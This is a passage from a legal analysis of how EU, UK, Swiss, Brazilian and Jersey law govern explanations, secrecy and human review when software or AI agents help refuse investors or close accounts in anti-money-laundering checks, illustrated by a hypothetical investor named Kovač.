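The arguments for including applicants are stronger. Article 76(5) refers to a decision to refuse to enter into a business relationship "with a customer" immediately before it sets out the right to an explanation. Someone refused at that stage is only an applicant, so "customer" must include applicants there, and it would be odd for the word to change meaning one line later. Other provisions use it in the same way. Firms must identify "the customer" when establishing a relationship, which normally means before the relationship exists. Recital 152 describes a refusal to enter into a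 relationship as an outcome that harms "the customer".

The purpose of the right supports the same reading. Refused applicants have the most obvious need for an explanation, and excluding them would leave the right mainly to people the firm had accepted. Refused individuals could still rely on the GDPR, but refused companies would have neither law to rely on. Unless a court decides otherwise, firms should treat every applicant as a customer when applying this right.

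### Why the AI Act seldom helps

Two provisions of the AI Act seem useful to an investor. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

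Both provisions apply only to high-risk systems, which anti-money-laundering and fraud systems seldom are. They would apply to the online lender that combines fraud and credit risk in a single number. That lender would have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and explain the system's role to anyone it refused, even if an employee made the final decision. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) notes that this goes beyond the GDPR, which is concerned with solely automated decisions and does not require explaining the system's role in the wider procedure. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

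Without Article 86, it is unclear whether Kovač must be told that AI was involved. If an agent recommends refusal and an employee checks the file and agrees, the GDPR's specific duty to disclose automated decision-making probably does not apply. The AMLR also does not expressly require the manager to mention the agent when explaining the decision. But if the employee relied on the agent's summary of the article, an explanation that omitted the agent would be incomplete. Kovač may want to dispute that summary, so the manager should tell her about it.

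### What investment-services law adds

MiFID II, the EU directive on markets in financial instruments, also requires banks and brokers that provide investment services to act in their clients' best interests and to give them information that is clear, fair and not misleading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied these duties to AI in a statement of 30 May 2024.

In *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), ESMA expects firms to be transparent about the role of AI in investment decision-making and to tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot or a similar automated system. A broker that uses AI to recommend funds to Kovač should therefore tell her so. The statement lists fraud detection among the possible uses of AI, but its expectations about disclosure do not specifically mention it, and screening a client for money laundering is not an investment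 decision. Reading the statement as requiring a separate notice about every monitoring system would stretch its meaning.

It can still restrict what a broker chooses to tell its clients. If a broker advertises that "an expert reviews every application" while employees approve refusals in batches without opening the files, the statement is misleading whether or not the broker had to describe its process. ESMA also expects firms to keep records of how they use AI and of related complaints, including those from potential clients. A broker that records these complaints together may notice that several applicants with similar names have reported the same false match.

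The statement is initial guidance on investment services for retail clients. Kovač's fund manager is mostly subject to separate fund legislation, so the statement may not cover it when it only sells her units in its own fund. If she buys the units through a broker, the statement covers the broker.

### Two letters to Kovač

Suppose the manager refused Kovač on 1 March 2028 because an analyst left the news match unresolved and an employee of the manager accepted the analyst's recommendation. She asks why. Many firms would send something like this:

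> Dear Ms Kovač,
>
> We cannot accept your application, following a comprehensive assessment using advanced technology. The decision reflects our legal obligations and our internal risk policy. It is final, and we cannot give further details for security reasons.

The letter would fit any applicant and any reason for the decision. Kovač cannot tell whether the problem was her passport, her income or her name, so she does not know what to correct. The letter's last sentence is also wrong, because the AMLR lets her challenge the decision.

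The following letter assumes that the manager has no suspicion it must keep confidential:

A letter refusing an investor's application could read: "Dear Ms Kovač, We refused your €50,000 application because we could not rule out that a newspaper report about a criminal investigation in Hungary was about you. Our software compared your name with names in news reports and found one that differs by a single letter, which raised your risk rating. An analyst at our administrator recommended refusal, and one of our employees agreed. They did not compare your age and occupation with those in the report. Without the match, we would have rated your application as low-risk and accepted it. If the report is not about you, you can reply to this letter or call us. It would help us to know whether you have ever run a company in Hungary. An employee who was not involved in the first decision will review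 your case and answer within five working days. You may also request a copy of your data, complain to the Slovenian data protection authority or go to court."

The second letter tells Kovač which of her data mattered, what the software and the employees each did, and what would have changed the result, without giving a formula or threshold. It does not name Marta Kovács, because the manager can explain the mistake without disclosing more about her than necessary. If Kovač needs to see the published article to dispute the match, the manager can consider giving her the link.

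An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" has to include the step that nobody carried out, so the sentence about age and occupation must stay, even though it is embarrassing and a cautious lawyer might delete it. An employee who has to write that sentence may also realise that the refusal was a mistake. The manager should then compare the two women's details at once, withdraw the refusal and apologise, without waiting for Kovač to prove that she is someone else.

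The correction must also reach the administrator's system, or the software may find the same article at the next check and raise Kovač's score again. If the administrator has passed the false match on to other funds, the GDPR generally requires the controller of those data, either the administrator or the manager, to tell those funds about the correction. Kovač can ask for the names of the funds.

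## What may be withheld from the investor

The fund manager could send Marta Kovač such a frank letter because it did not suspect her of laundering money. If it had, it could have broken the law by telling her either too much or too little. Firms may also want to withhold how they detect suspicious customers, or what their vendor regards as a trade secret, but the law protects that information less strongly.

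### What the ban on tipping off covers

Article 73 of the AMLR, which Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) reproduces with the relevant definitions, binds firms and their directors, employees and agents. They may not tell the customer or any third person that:

- the firm is assessing, or has assessed, transactions or activities for a possible suspicion;
- it is sending, will send or has sent information to the financial intelligence unit;
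- someone is carrying out, or may carry out, a money-laundering analysis.

The ban on tipping off starts before anyone has decided to make a report, and it has no end date. It covers past assessments, so the manager may not tell Kovač that it once examined one of her payments for suspicion and found nothing wrong. National laws already contain such a ban, and the AMLR's version applies from 10 July 2027.

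Article 73's ban on disclosure makes sense only for information about a particular customer's case. Read literally, it would also forbid privacy notices that mention monitoring, which the GDPR requires, because they tell every customer that an analysis "may be" carried out. Even in a particular customer's case, the manager can still ask the questions that ordinary due diligence requires.

The AMLR's preamble gives two reasons for the ban on disclosing reports. Authorities need confidentiality to freeze and seize assets, and news of a report could damage the reputation of people who have done nothing wrong. The ban therefore also protects Kovač, because the manager may not tell her business partner about a report either.

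Firms may disclose a suspicion to supervisors, to criminal investigators and prosecutors, and generally to other obliged entities in their group. Two financial firms involved in the same transaction may discuss that transaction, but not earlier or later ones. The administrator counts as part of the manager for the work it does, so the two can discuss a suspicion. A vendor that only licenses the software is probably a third person, so the manager should not send it a live case to find out why the model raised an alert.

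Firms can also share suspicions in a formal information-sharing partnership if the financial intelligence unit that received the report agrees. They may share AI-generated information only if people adequately oversaw the process, and they must assess what they receive before acting on it. Several firms could therefore become wary of Kovač without being allowed to tell her why.

### How secrecy limits access to data

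Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict people's data rights for purposes such as preventing crime. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights. A firm cannot create such a restriction through its own policy.

The AMLR has no article that expressly restricts access to data. Recital 157 confirms that people have a right of access to data processed under the regulation. It adds that access to information about a suspicion report would seriously undermine the fight against money laundering, so restrictions under Article 23 "might therefore be justified". Article 73 clearly prevents a firm from handing over the report itself. For the rest of the file, much still depends on national law.

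A&O Shearman notes that the Dutch restriction copies the wording of Article 23. In the bunq case, the court weighed the bank's interests against the customer's. Belgian law goes further and, for anti-money-laundering data, entirely suspends the rights to information, access, correction and objection, along with the protection against automated decisions in Article 22. The National Bank of Belgium's *Personal data processing and protection* explains that the law departs from the GDPR because financial institutions perform a task in the public interest. That may justify hiding a report, but hiding a report does not seem to require letting software decide alone. From July 2027, Belgian firms must in any case follow the AMLR's rules on human intervention and explanations.

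Belgium's data protection authority allowed broad secrecy in Autorité de protection des données' *Décision 99/2021 du 07 septembre 2021* (2021). A company director had asked a bank for his data and received a table that mostly named types of data, such as "email address", without the data themselves. The authority dismissed his complaint, reasoning that he already knew what he had supplied and that the bank had collected the rest, including data about criminal offences, under anti-money-laundering law.

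This reasoning is weak because it relies on exceptions to the duty to give notice under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR. The right of access in Article 15 has no such exceptions, and it exists partly so that people can find errors. If a bank tells Kovač only that it holds "data about criminal offences", she cannot discover that the offences are those alleged against Marta Kovács.

Ordinary records remain accessible even when a case involves crime. According to the EDPB's *Right of access*, Italy's data protection authority fined a bank €100,000 over its handling of a fraud victim's request for recordings of his calls to customer service. He needed the recordings to contest a transfer of about €10,000, and the bank supplied them only after the authority opened proceedings.

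The AMLR's right to an explanation and a challenge applies "except in relation to a report". This exception is better read as covering only the report, because it doesn't mention the decisions around it. A firm might argue that it also covers an account closure that follows a report, but then the firm could remove a customer's right to an explanation by reporting her. On the narrower reading, she can still ask about the closure, but the firm's answer must leave out the report.

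The investor also cannot claim compensation from the firm for a report it made in good faith, even if no crime occurred. That immunity covers giving information to the financial intelligence unit but does not expressly cover closing accounts.

### Reports, detection methods and trade secrets

| What the firm wants to hide | Legal basis | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it has reported a suspicion or is assessing one | AMLR Article 73 | Very strong: the firm may not choose to tell the customer | A report about a €90,000 payment |
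| How its detection works | National law under GDPR Article 23 | Moderate: depends on whether the detail would help criminals | The amount that triggers an alert |
| A vendor's trade secret | The GDPR's protection of other people's rights | Weakest: an authority or court weighs it against the customer's interest, as in Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The weight given to rare surnames |

A firm ignores these differences when its letter refuses all details "for security reasons". Article 73 does not mention algorithms, so a firm cannot use it to withhold an alert threshold. To withhold the threshold, the firm needs to show that launderers could use it to avoid detection. The AMLR's right to an explanation has no written exception for methods or trade secrets, but a firm can usually explain a decision without revealing either.

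Data can reveal a report indirectly. Suppose the software adds 30 points to a customer's risk score whenever the compliance officer files a report. If Kovač receives a score history that jumps from 25 to 55 on a day when nothing else happened, she can infer that a report was filed. The manager should withhold that part of the history and give her the rest. A program that drafts explanations could also reveal the report by including a statement that her score would have been lower "without the report". Customer-facing software, including chatbots, should therefore have no access to reports.

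### An account closed after a report

Suppose Kovač has become an investor. On 5 March 2029 the fund receives €90,000 for her account from a company she has never mentioned. The manager asks her twice for documents showing where the money came from, and she does not reply. The compliance officer reports the payment, an employee decides to end the relationship, and Kovač asks why.

A report does not in itself oblige a firm to close an account, but incomplete due diligence does. The research service of the German Bundestag describes a similar duty in German law, which applies even without any suspicion, though the bank must act proportionately. The missing documents are therefore a true reason that the manager can give:

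> We ended our relationship with you because we could not establish where the €90,000 we received on 5 March came from. We asked you for documents on 6 and 20 March but did not receive them. The law requires us to end a relationship when we cannot complete our checks. If you send the documents now, an employee who was not involved in the decision will review it. The law sometimes limits what we can tell customers. We include this sentence in every such letter, so you cannot infer anything about your own case from it.

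The manager must not add that it has made a report or that it is waiting for the authorities. It also should not invent a technical fault, or claim that documents are missing if Kovač sent them. If she sent everything and the manager still suspects her, the only reason it can give may be that the relationship carries more risk than it is willing to accept. That reason must also be true, and it tells her little.

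Refusing to explain an account closure can reveal more than a careful explanation would. Suppose the manager closes 100 accounts a year, 20 of them after a report. If it explains the other 80 closures and writes "we cannot comment" only to those 20 customers, each of them can conclude that the manager has reported them.

Now suppose the manager gives a specific reason wherever one exists independently of a report, which it can do for 70 of the 80 customers it has not reported and 14 of the 20 it has. The other 16 customers receive the same general wording about risk, and the manager has reported six of them. A customer who gets that letter therefore has a 37.5 per cent chance of having been reported, compared with 20 per cent across all 100 customers. Sending everyone the general letter would keep the chance at 20 per cent, but would deny 84 customers a reason the manager could lawfully give.

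According to Mondaq's *You Can Say More Than You Think*, US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may link an account closure to possible suspicious activity if it does not reveal a report. Such a statement is not unlawful just because the customer might deduce that there was a report. EU firms should not copy the wording, because Article 73 also protects the assessment of a suspicion. The point about deduction is still persuasive, since a customer may guess at a report after almost any closure.

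### Who else can examine the file

The data protection authority may be able to check what Kovač cannot see. Under recital 157, she can ask it to examine whether the firm processed her data lawfully. The authority can then tell her that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful, without disclosing the report.

French Business Law's *Article L561-45 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* explains France's version of this procedure, in which a person exercises the right of access through CNIL, the national authority. A CNIL member who is or was a member of one of three senior courts investigates and makes any necessary changes. CNIL can pass on the data if the financial intelligence unit agrees that this would not reveal a report or defeat the purpose of the anti-money-laundering checks. Otherwise, CNIL tells the person only that it has carried out its own checks.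 Kovač could therefore have a false match corrected without learning that it existed, and she would not know whether to expect better treatment.

A financial supervisor can see the reports too, and can compare many cases to find out whether a firm closes accounts carelessly. But the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive binds the supervisor's staff to professional secrecy. Under the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), they may generally disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form. Someone whose complaint leads to an inspection may therefore never learn its results.

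An independent ombudsman who can see the file could give a more direct answer. A bank's own complaints office may add little. In an Austrian case published by Jusline, a customer wanted her bank to reverse the termination of her accounts and asked on what basis it was questioning her transactions. The bank's ombudsman replied by citing the bank's legal duties to monitor customers and check the origin of their money.

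A Belgian bill would create an outside body to review banks' decisions to refuse or close payment accounts. The body would see the bank's reasons, including any suspicion, and could overturn the decision, but would tell the customer only whether the decision was "founded" or "unfounded". In *Avis n° 144/2026 du 3 juillet 2026* (2026), the Belgian data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) accepts the basic idea. It describes anti-money-laundering data as having "structural opacity" and warns that errors or bias in profiling algorithms can unfairly exclude people from banking.

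The authority doubts, however, that the new body would have enough expertise, and suggests sending reasons based on anti-money-laundering law to the National Bank instead. Fewer people would then see sensitive files. But if the National Bank also answered the customer, the letterhead alone would reveal the kind of reason, so all answers would have to come from the same office. The bill would not help Kovač with her fund holding, because it covers only payment accounts.

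Article 73 also has a gap. Its exception for "competent authorities" covers financial intelligence units, anti-money-laundering supervisors, criminal investigators and other public bodies with designated anti-money-laundering tasks, but does not mention data protection authorities, ombudsmen or civil courts. Recital 157 implies that the data protection authority and the courts can review a case, which they could hardly do without the file. A court would probably read the ban as allowing both to see the file, but an ombudsman may need express authority in national law.

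### Two British judgments on a bank's suspicion

Two British cases show how much depends on whether the court examines the grounds for suspicion. NatWest froze one of Mr Lonsdale's accounts for eight days in March 2017, then all of them that December. He requested his data and received four pages. Kingsley Napley's *Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports may not amount to Tipping-off* (2018) reports that the High Court rejected the bank's argument that information about its decisions to freeze his accounts was not his personal data.

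NatWest had referred to its reports in its defence, so Lonsdale asked to see them. The bank objected that showing them to him might be tipping off, but gave no evidence of harm. The court ordered the bank to disclose them within 14 days, during which the National Crime Agency could object. Simmons & Simmons' *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank plc* (2019) notes that the agency does not appear to have objected, and that the bank would have had to prove at trial that its suspicion was genuine, but the parties settled before then.

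The second customer lived on disability benefits. Meakin (2026) explains in *High Court Dismisses Injunction Application To Prevent Current Account Closure* that Starling Bank told him it was closing his accounts for "regulatory reasons". He asked the High Court to stop the closure. On the day of the hearing, the bank's lawyer revealed that the National Crime Agency had informed the bank of a suspicion report about his account. The court held that the report gave the bank sufficient basis for suspicion, which allowed it to close the accounts without notice. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal.

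The Starling hearing was an urgent application, not a full trial, but a customer who first learns the decisive fact at the hearing can hardly answer it. The approach in Lonsdale is fairer, because a report proves that someone had a suspicion but not that it was sound. EU courts may find Lonsdale harder to follow, because the British tipping-off offence requires that a disclosure be likely to prejudice an investigation, while Article 73 contains no such condition. An EU firm therefore cannot decide for itself that an old report has become harmless.

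### Whether the secrecy is justified

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure shows criminals what to avoid. An older article in Revue Banque, a French banking journal, warns that a dishonest client could combine the rights of access and correction to learn how the bank's detection tools work. Mondaq's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud And Account Closures* points out that disclosure could also discourage firms from reporting at all.

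The opposing argument starts from the low threshold for reporting a customer. According to Collas Crill's *Give Me My Money Back* (2026), Guernsey courts accept a suspicion if there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that assets come from crime. The law firm has seen suspicion fall on private people who resented intrusive questions and on families who had lost their documents in fires or floods. Such customers could often clear up the misunderstanding if they knew about it.

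The risk of evasion justifies hiding alert thresholds and reports that an authority is still investigating, but not a mistaken identity, since a launderer gains nothing from learning that the bank has confused two people. The case for secrecy also weakens with time, yet the AMLR sets no end date for its ban on disclosure. If the manager ends the relationship in March 2029, it must generally delete the file in March 2034, including the proof of any mistake. The legislature could allow the financial intelligence unit to release a firm from the ban once disclosure can no longer harm an investigation.

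## Comparable rules outside the EU

A London broker sells funds online to investors in the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its software gives each applicant a fraud score from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone above 70, with no employee involved. It refuses two honest people who each score 82: Marta Kovač in Ljubljana and Owen Price, a fictional teacher in Cardiff.

Until February 2026, Kovač and Price could have relied on almost identical rules, because the UK kept the GDPR as domestic law (the UK GDPR) when it left the EU. Now the EU rules that apply to Kovač prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while the UK rules that apply to Price permit them by default.

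### How the UK replaced Article 22

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The change is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old Article 22 still covers a refusal made on 4 February.

UK firms may now generally let software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They no longer have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 22C requires the firm to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

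Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, and these could easily affect the London broker. If 25 of Price's 82 points came from a poor match between his selfie and his passport photograph, the refusal would rest partly on biometric data. The broker could rely on explicit consent only if Price had consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, which is unlikely if the score also draws on credit records. Otherwise the broker would need a substantial public interest, and the decision would have to be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A simpler option would be to send poor photograph matches to an employee and leave them out of the automatic score. Price would then have scored 57, and the software would have accepted him.

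The firm also needs a lawful basis for using the data. UK law now has a category of "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention, which firms can rely on without weighing them against the person's rights, except for solely automated decisions with significant effects. *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), part of draft guidance from the UK data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes the example of a financial firm that looks for fraud in data from credit agencies, bank accounts, online marketplaces and social media. The firm can rely on ordinary legitimate interests, but must show that the processing is necessary and weigh it against people's rights. An EU firm that used marketplace or social media data in a money-laundering decision would also have to comply with the AMLR's restriction to due diligence data.

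For money-laundering checks, the ICO accepts that a legal obligation can justify automated decisions even if no law specifically requires automation. Automation must still be a reasonable and proportionate way to comply. The UK's anti-money-laundering regulations have no equivalent of the AMLR's list of decisions that need human intervention.

### Human involvement in the UK

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases count. They could use this power to settle whether an employee who approves 200 applications with one click is meaningfully involved, or to treat a cursory review as sufficient.

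For now, the best guide to the UK rules is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Consultation on it closed on 29 May, and the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, 2026). Under the draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a reviewer needs much the same competence, information and authority as under the EU guidelines. The review must come before the firm applies the decision to the person. Designing the software or making occasional spot checks does not count as review.

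The ICO is more lenient about fixed rules. It considers that a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That reasoning is sensible for card types but would be weak for the broker's refusal of everyone who scored above 70, because software evaluated Price to produce the score, even though a person chose the threshold. The argument does not arise under the AMLR, which covers automated processes of every kind.

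The UK and the EU also use "human intervention" to mean different things. In the UK, it means a review that the person affected can request after an automated decision, and the ICO distinguishes this from human involvement in making the decision. The AMLR's "meaningful human intervention" must be part of the decision itself. A compliance manual that promises "human intervention on request" could therefore describe a process that is lawful in the UK but unlawful in the EU.

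AI agents make it harder to identify where the decision happens. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (2026) says that the ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

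### The UK's exemption for preventing crime

The UK *Data Protection Act 2018* lets a firm set aside certain data rights when applying them would be likely to prejudice the prevention, investigation or detection of crime. A bank has to identify the information that would cause this harm, and cannot set aside the rights for a whole file merely because it concerns money laundering.

The exemption's original list of rights includes access, correction, erasure and objection, but not those in Article 22. The 2025 Act's consequential amendments do not add the new articles to that list. The broker may therefore be able to refuse Price a copy of its detection rules, but it seems it must still tell him about the decision and let a person review it.

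The 2025 Act's separate rules for law enforcement support this reading. Police may withhold the safeguards where necessary to protect an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament gave private firms no such option. The police rule would be a useful model for cases where even a careful explanation could warn a criminal, because a person would check the decision even if the customer didn't know enough to request a review.

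### When a British bank closes an account

Separate rules cover the closure of payment accounts, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. For open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, a provider must normally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* explains that the old rules required no reasons. The notice must also mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine the case independently.

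The exceptions remove much of this protection from customers whom a bank suspects. A bank need not give notice if it cannot complete its due diligence or has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between its service and serious crime. An earlier draft required a reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the threshold after the industry objected that the original test would be too hard to meet.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, reported in 2024 that inactivity and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing accounts. The exceptions therefore apply to one of the two main groups, the cases involving concerns about financial crime. The Starling customer described earlier would probably have gained little from the new rules, because the court found that his bank had sufficient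 grounds for suspicion.

An alert alone should not be enough to use the serious-crime exception. If only 4 per cent of a bank's alerts are correct, as in the earlier triage example, the bank needs more evidence before it can reasonably suspect a particular customer. The FCA's guidance on account terminations, updated in May 2026, repeats the 90-day minimum and its exceptions, according to A&O Shearman. These rules cover payment services, so they would not normally help an investor whose broker closes an account that holds only funds.

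### Switzerland, Brazil and Jersey

Switzerland has no general ban on fully automated decisions. Article 21 of its revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since 1 September 2023, requires a firm to inform people of a decision that is based exclusively on automated processing and has legal consequences or a considerable adverse effect. They may state their position and ask for a natural person to review the decision. These duties do not apply if the person explicitly consented to automation, or if the decision concerns a contract and grants what the person asked for. A Swiss broker can therefore accept an investor automatically without triggering Article 21, while the AMLR requires human intervention even for an acceptance. Individuals who wilfully fail to give the required information risk a criminal fine of up to 250,000 Swiss francs.

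Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their consumer or credit profile. The 2018 text required a natural person to conduct the review. An amendment removed that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A firm could therefore argue that running the case through a second program is enough. This would help Price little if the second program used the same wrong data. The firm must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, except for commercial secrets. If it withholds information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

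Jersey, an island where many investment funds are based, stayed close to the EU model. Article 38 of the Data Protection (Jersey) Law 2018 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Jersey's exemption for crime prevention is worded more broadly than the British one. It covers data subjects' rights generally, so it seems to apply to Article 38 where following that article would be likely to prejudice crime prevention. An investor in Jersey may therefore have a stronger right than Price in an ordinary case but a weaker one in a fraud case.

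| | Serious decision by software alone | Definition of human involvement | Human review on request | Fraud and money-laundering checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited, with three exceptions; the AMLR also reserves listed decisions for human intervention | Guidelines and case law require real influence | Yes, where an exception applies | No general exemption; laws may restrict some rights |
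| UK | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Must be "meaningful"; ministers can specify cases | Yes | Exemption covers access but apparently not the safeguards |
| Switzerland | Allowed, with a duty to inform | None in the statute | Yes, unless the person consented or the firm granted the contractual request | No specific exemption in Article 21 |
| Brazil | Allowed | None in the statute | A review, but not expressly by a person | No specific exemption in Article 20 |
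| Jersey | Prohibited, with exceptions like the EU's | None in the statute | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | Exemption appears to reach automated decisions |

Anti-money-laundering laws and regulators' guidance can add to these rules. A firm should check the current consolidated text of each statute before relying on it.

### What Kovač and Price can demand

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says firms should give people a specific explanation of each decision, including the factors that contributed to it and how to challenge it. A general privacy notice is not enough. The London broker that refused Price should therefore tell him why without waiting for him to ask. He can then send evidence and have a suitably trained person reconsider the refusal. The broker must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex. Price cannot object merely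 because software refused him if the broker has a lawful basis, used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards.

Kovač can make that objection if the EU's GDPR applies to the broker. The broker would have to justify automation under one of the three exceptions, most likely the contract exception, yet it could easily have asked an employee to check her application the same day. She can also demand human intervention and an explanation of the logic. Because the broker is established in the UK, the UK GDPR protects her too, wherever she lives. The broker must therefore give her the British safeguards as well as comply with the stricter EU rule.

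The difference matters most for people who never complain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the broker's software recommends refusing 400 applicants in each market, and 100 of the recommendations in each are wrong. In the EU, an employee spends ten minutes on every case before the refusal and corrects half of the errors, which takes about 67 hours and leaves 50 people wrongly refused. In the UK, the software refuses all 400. If 10 of the 100 wrongly refused people complain and a reviewer corrects eight of those cases, 92 people remain wrongly refused. If clearer letters persuade 40 to complain and the reviewer corrects the same share, 68 remain. A careless employee in the EU would reduce its advantage, but the example illustrates how heavily the British approach depends on the quality of the first letter.

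If the broker adds a reviewer who genuinely considers each case, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Price loses all four safeguards, though he can still request his data. Kovač also loses the protection of Article 22. She keeps a separate right to an explanation and a challenge only if the firm that refused her is subject to the AMLR.

### When EU law applies to a firm based elsewhere

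Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to a firm outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there, and the data processing relates to that activity. A Slovenian version of the firm's website, prices in euros and advertisements aimed at Slovenian investors would be strong evidence of an offer, but it is not enough that Kovač can open the website from Ljubljana. The rule depends on her location, not her nationality, so it would also protect Price if he moved to Lisbon and applied from there.

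A firm covered in this way must usually appoint a representative in the EU. Kovač can complain to the Slovenian authority, but that authority may struggle to enforce a decision against a company whose staff and assets are all in London. If she mainly wants a person to review her case, a complaint to the ICO may be quicker.

Whether the AMLR applies depends more on where the firm is established than it does under the GDPR. A London broker without an EU branch or subsidiary is generally not an obliged entity, even if the GDPR covers its dealings with Kovač. If it serves her through a subsidiary in Dublin, the subsidiary is an obliged entity, and from 10 July 2027 it will need meaningful human intervention before refusing her. This holds even if the subsidiary uses its London parent's software.

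An EU group with a branch or subsidiary in a country with less strict anti-money-laundering rules must ensure that the branch or subsidiary follows the AMLR's requirements or equivalent ones, including those on data protection. It is unsettled whether a country's rules are less strict if they lack a provision like Article 76(5). An EU fund group with a subsidiary in Jersey would avoid the question by having a person review refusals there too.

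EU law may even help Price in Cardiff. Suppose a company in Vienna calculates the fraud score as a controller and sells it to the London broker. The GDPR applies to the company's processing because the company is established in the EU, wherever the people it scores live. If the broker draws strongly on the score, Price could argue under SCHUFA that the score is itself an automated decision and ask the company to explain it. He would then have an EU claim against the company and a British claim against the broker for the same refusal.
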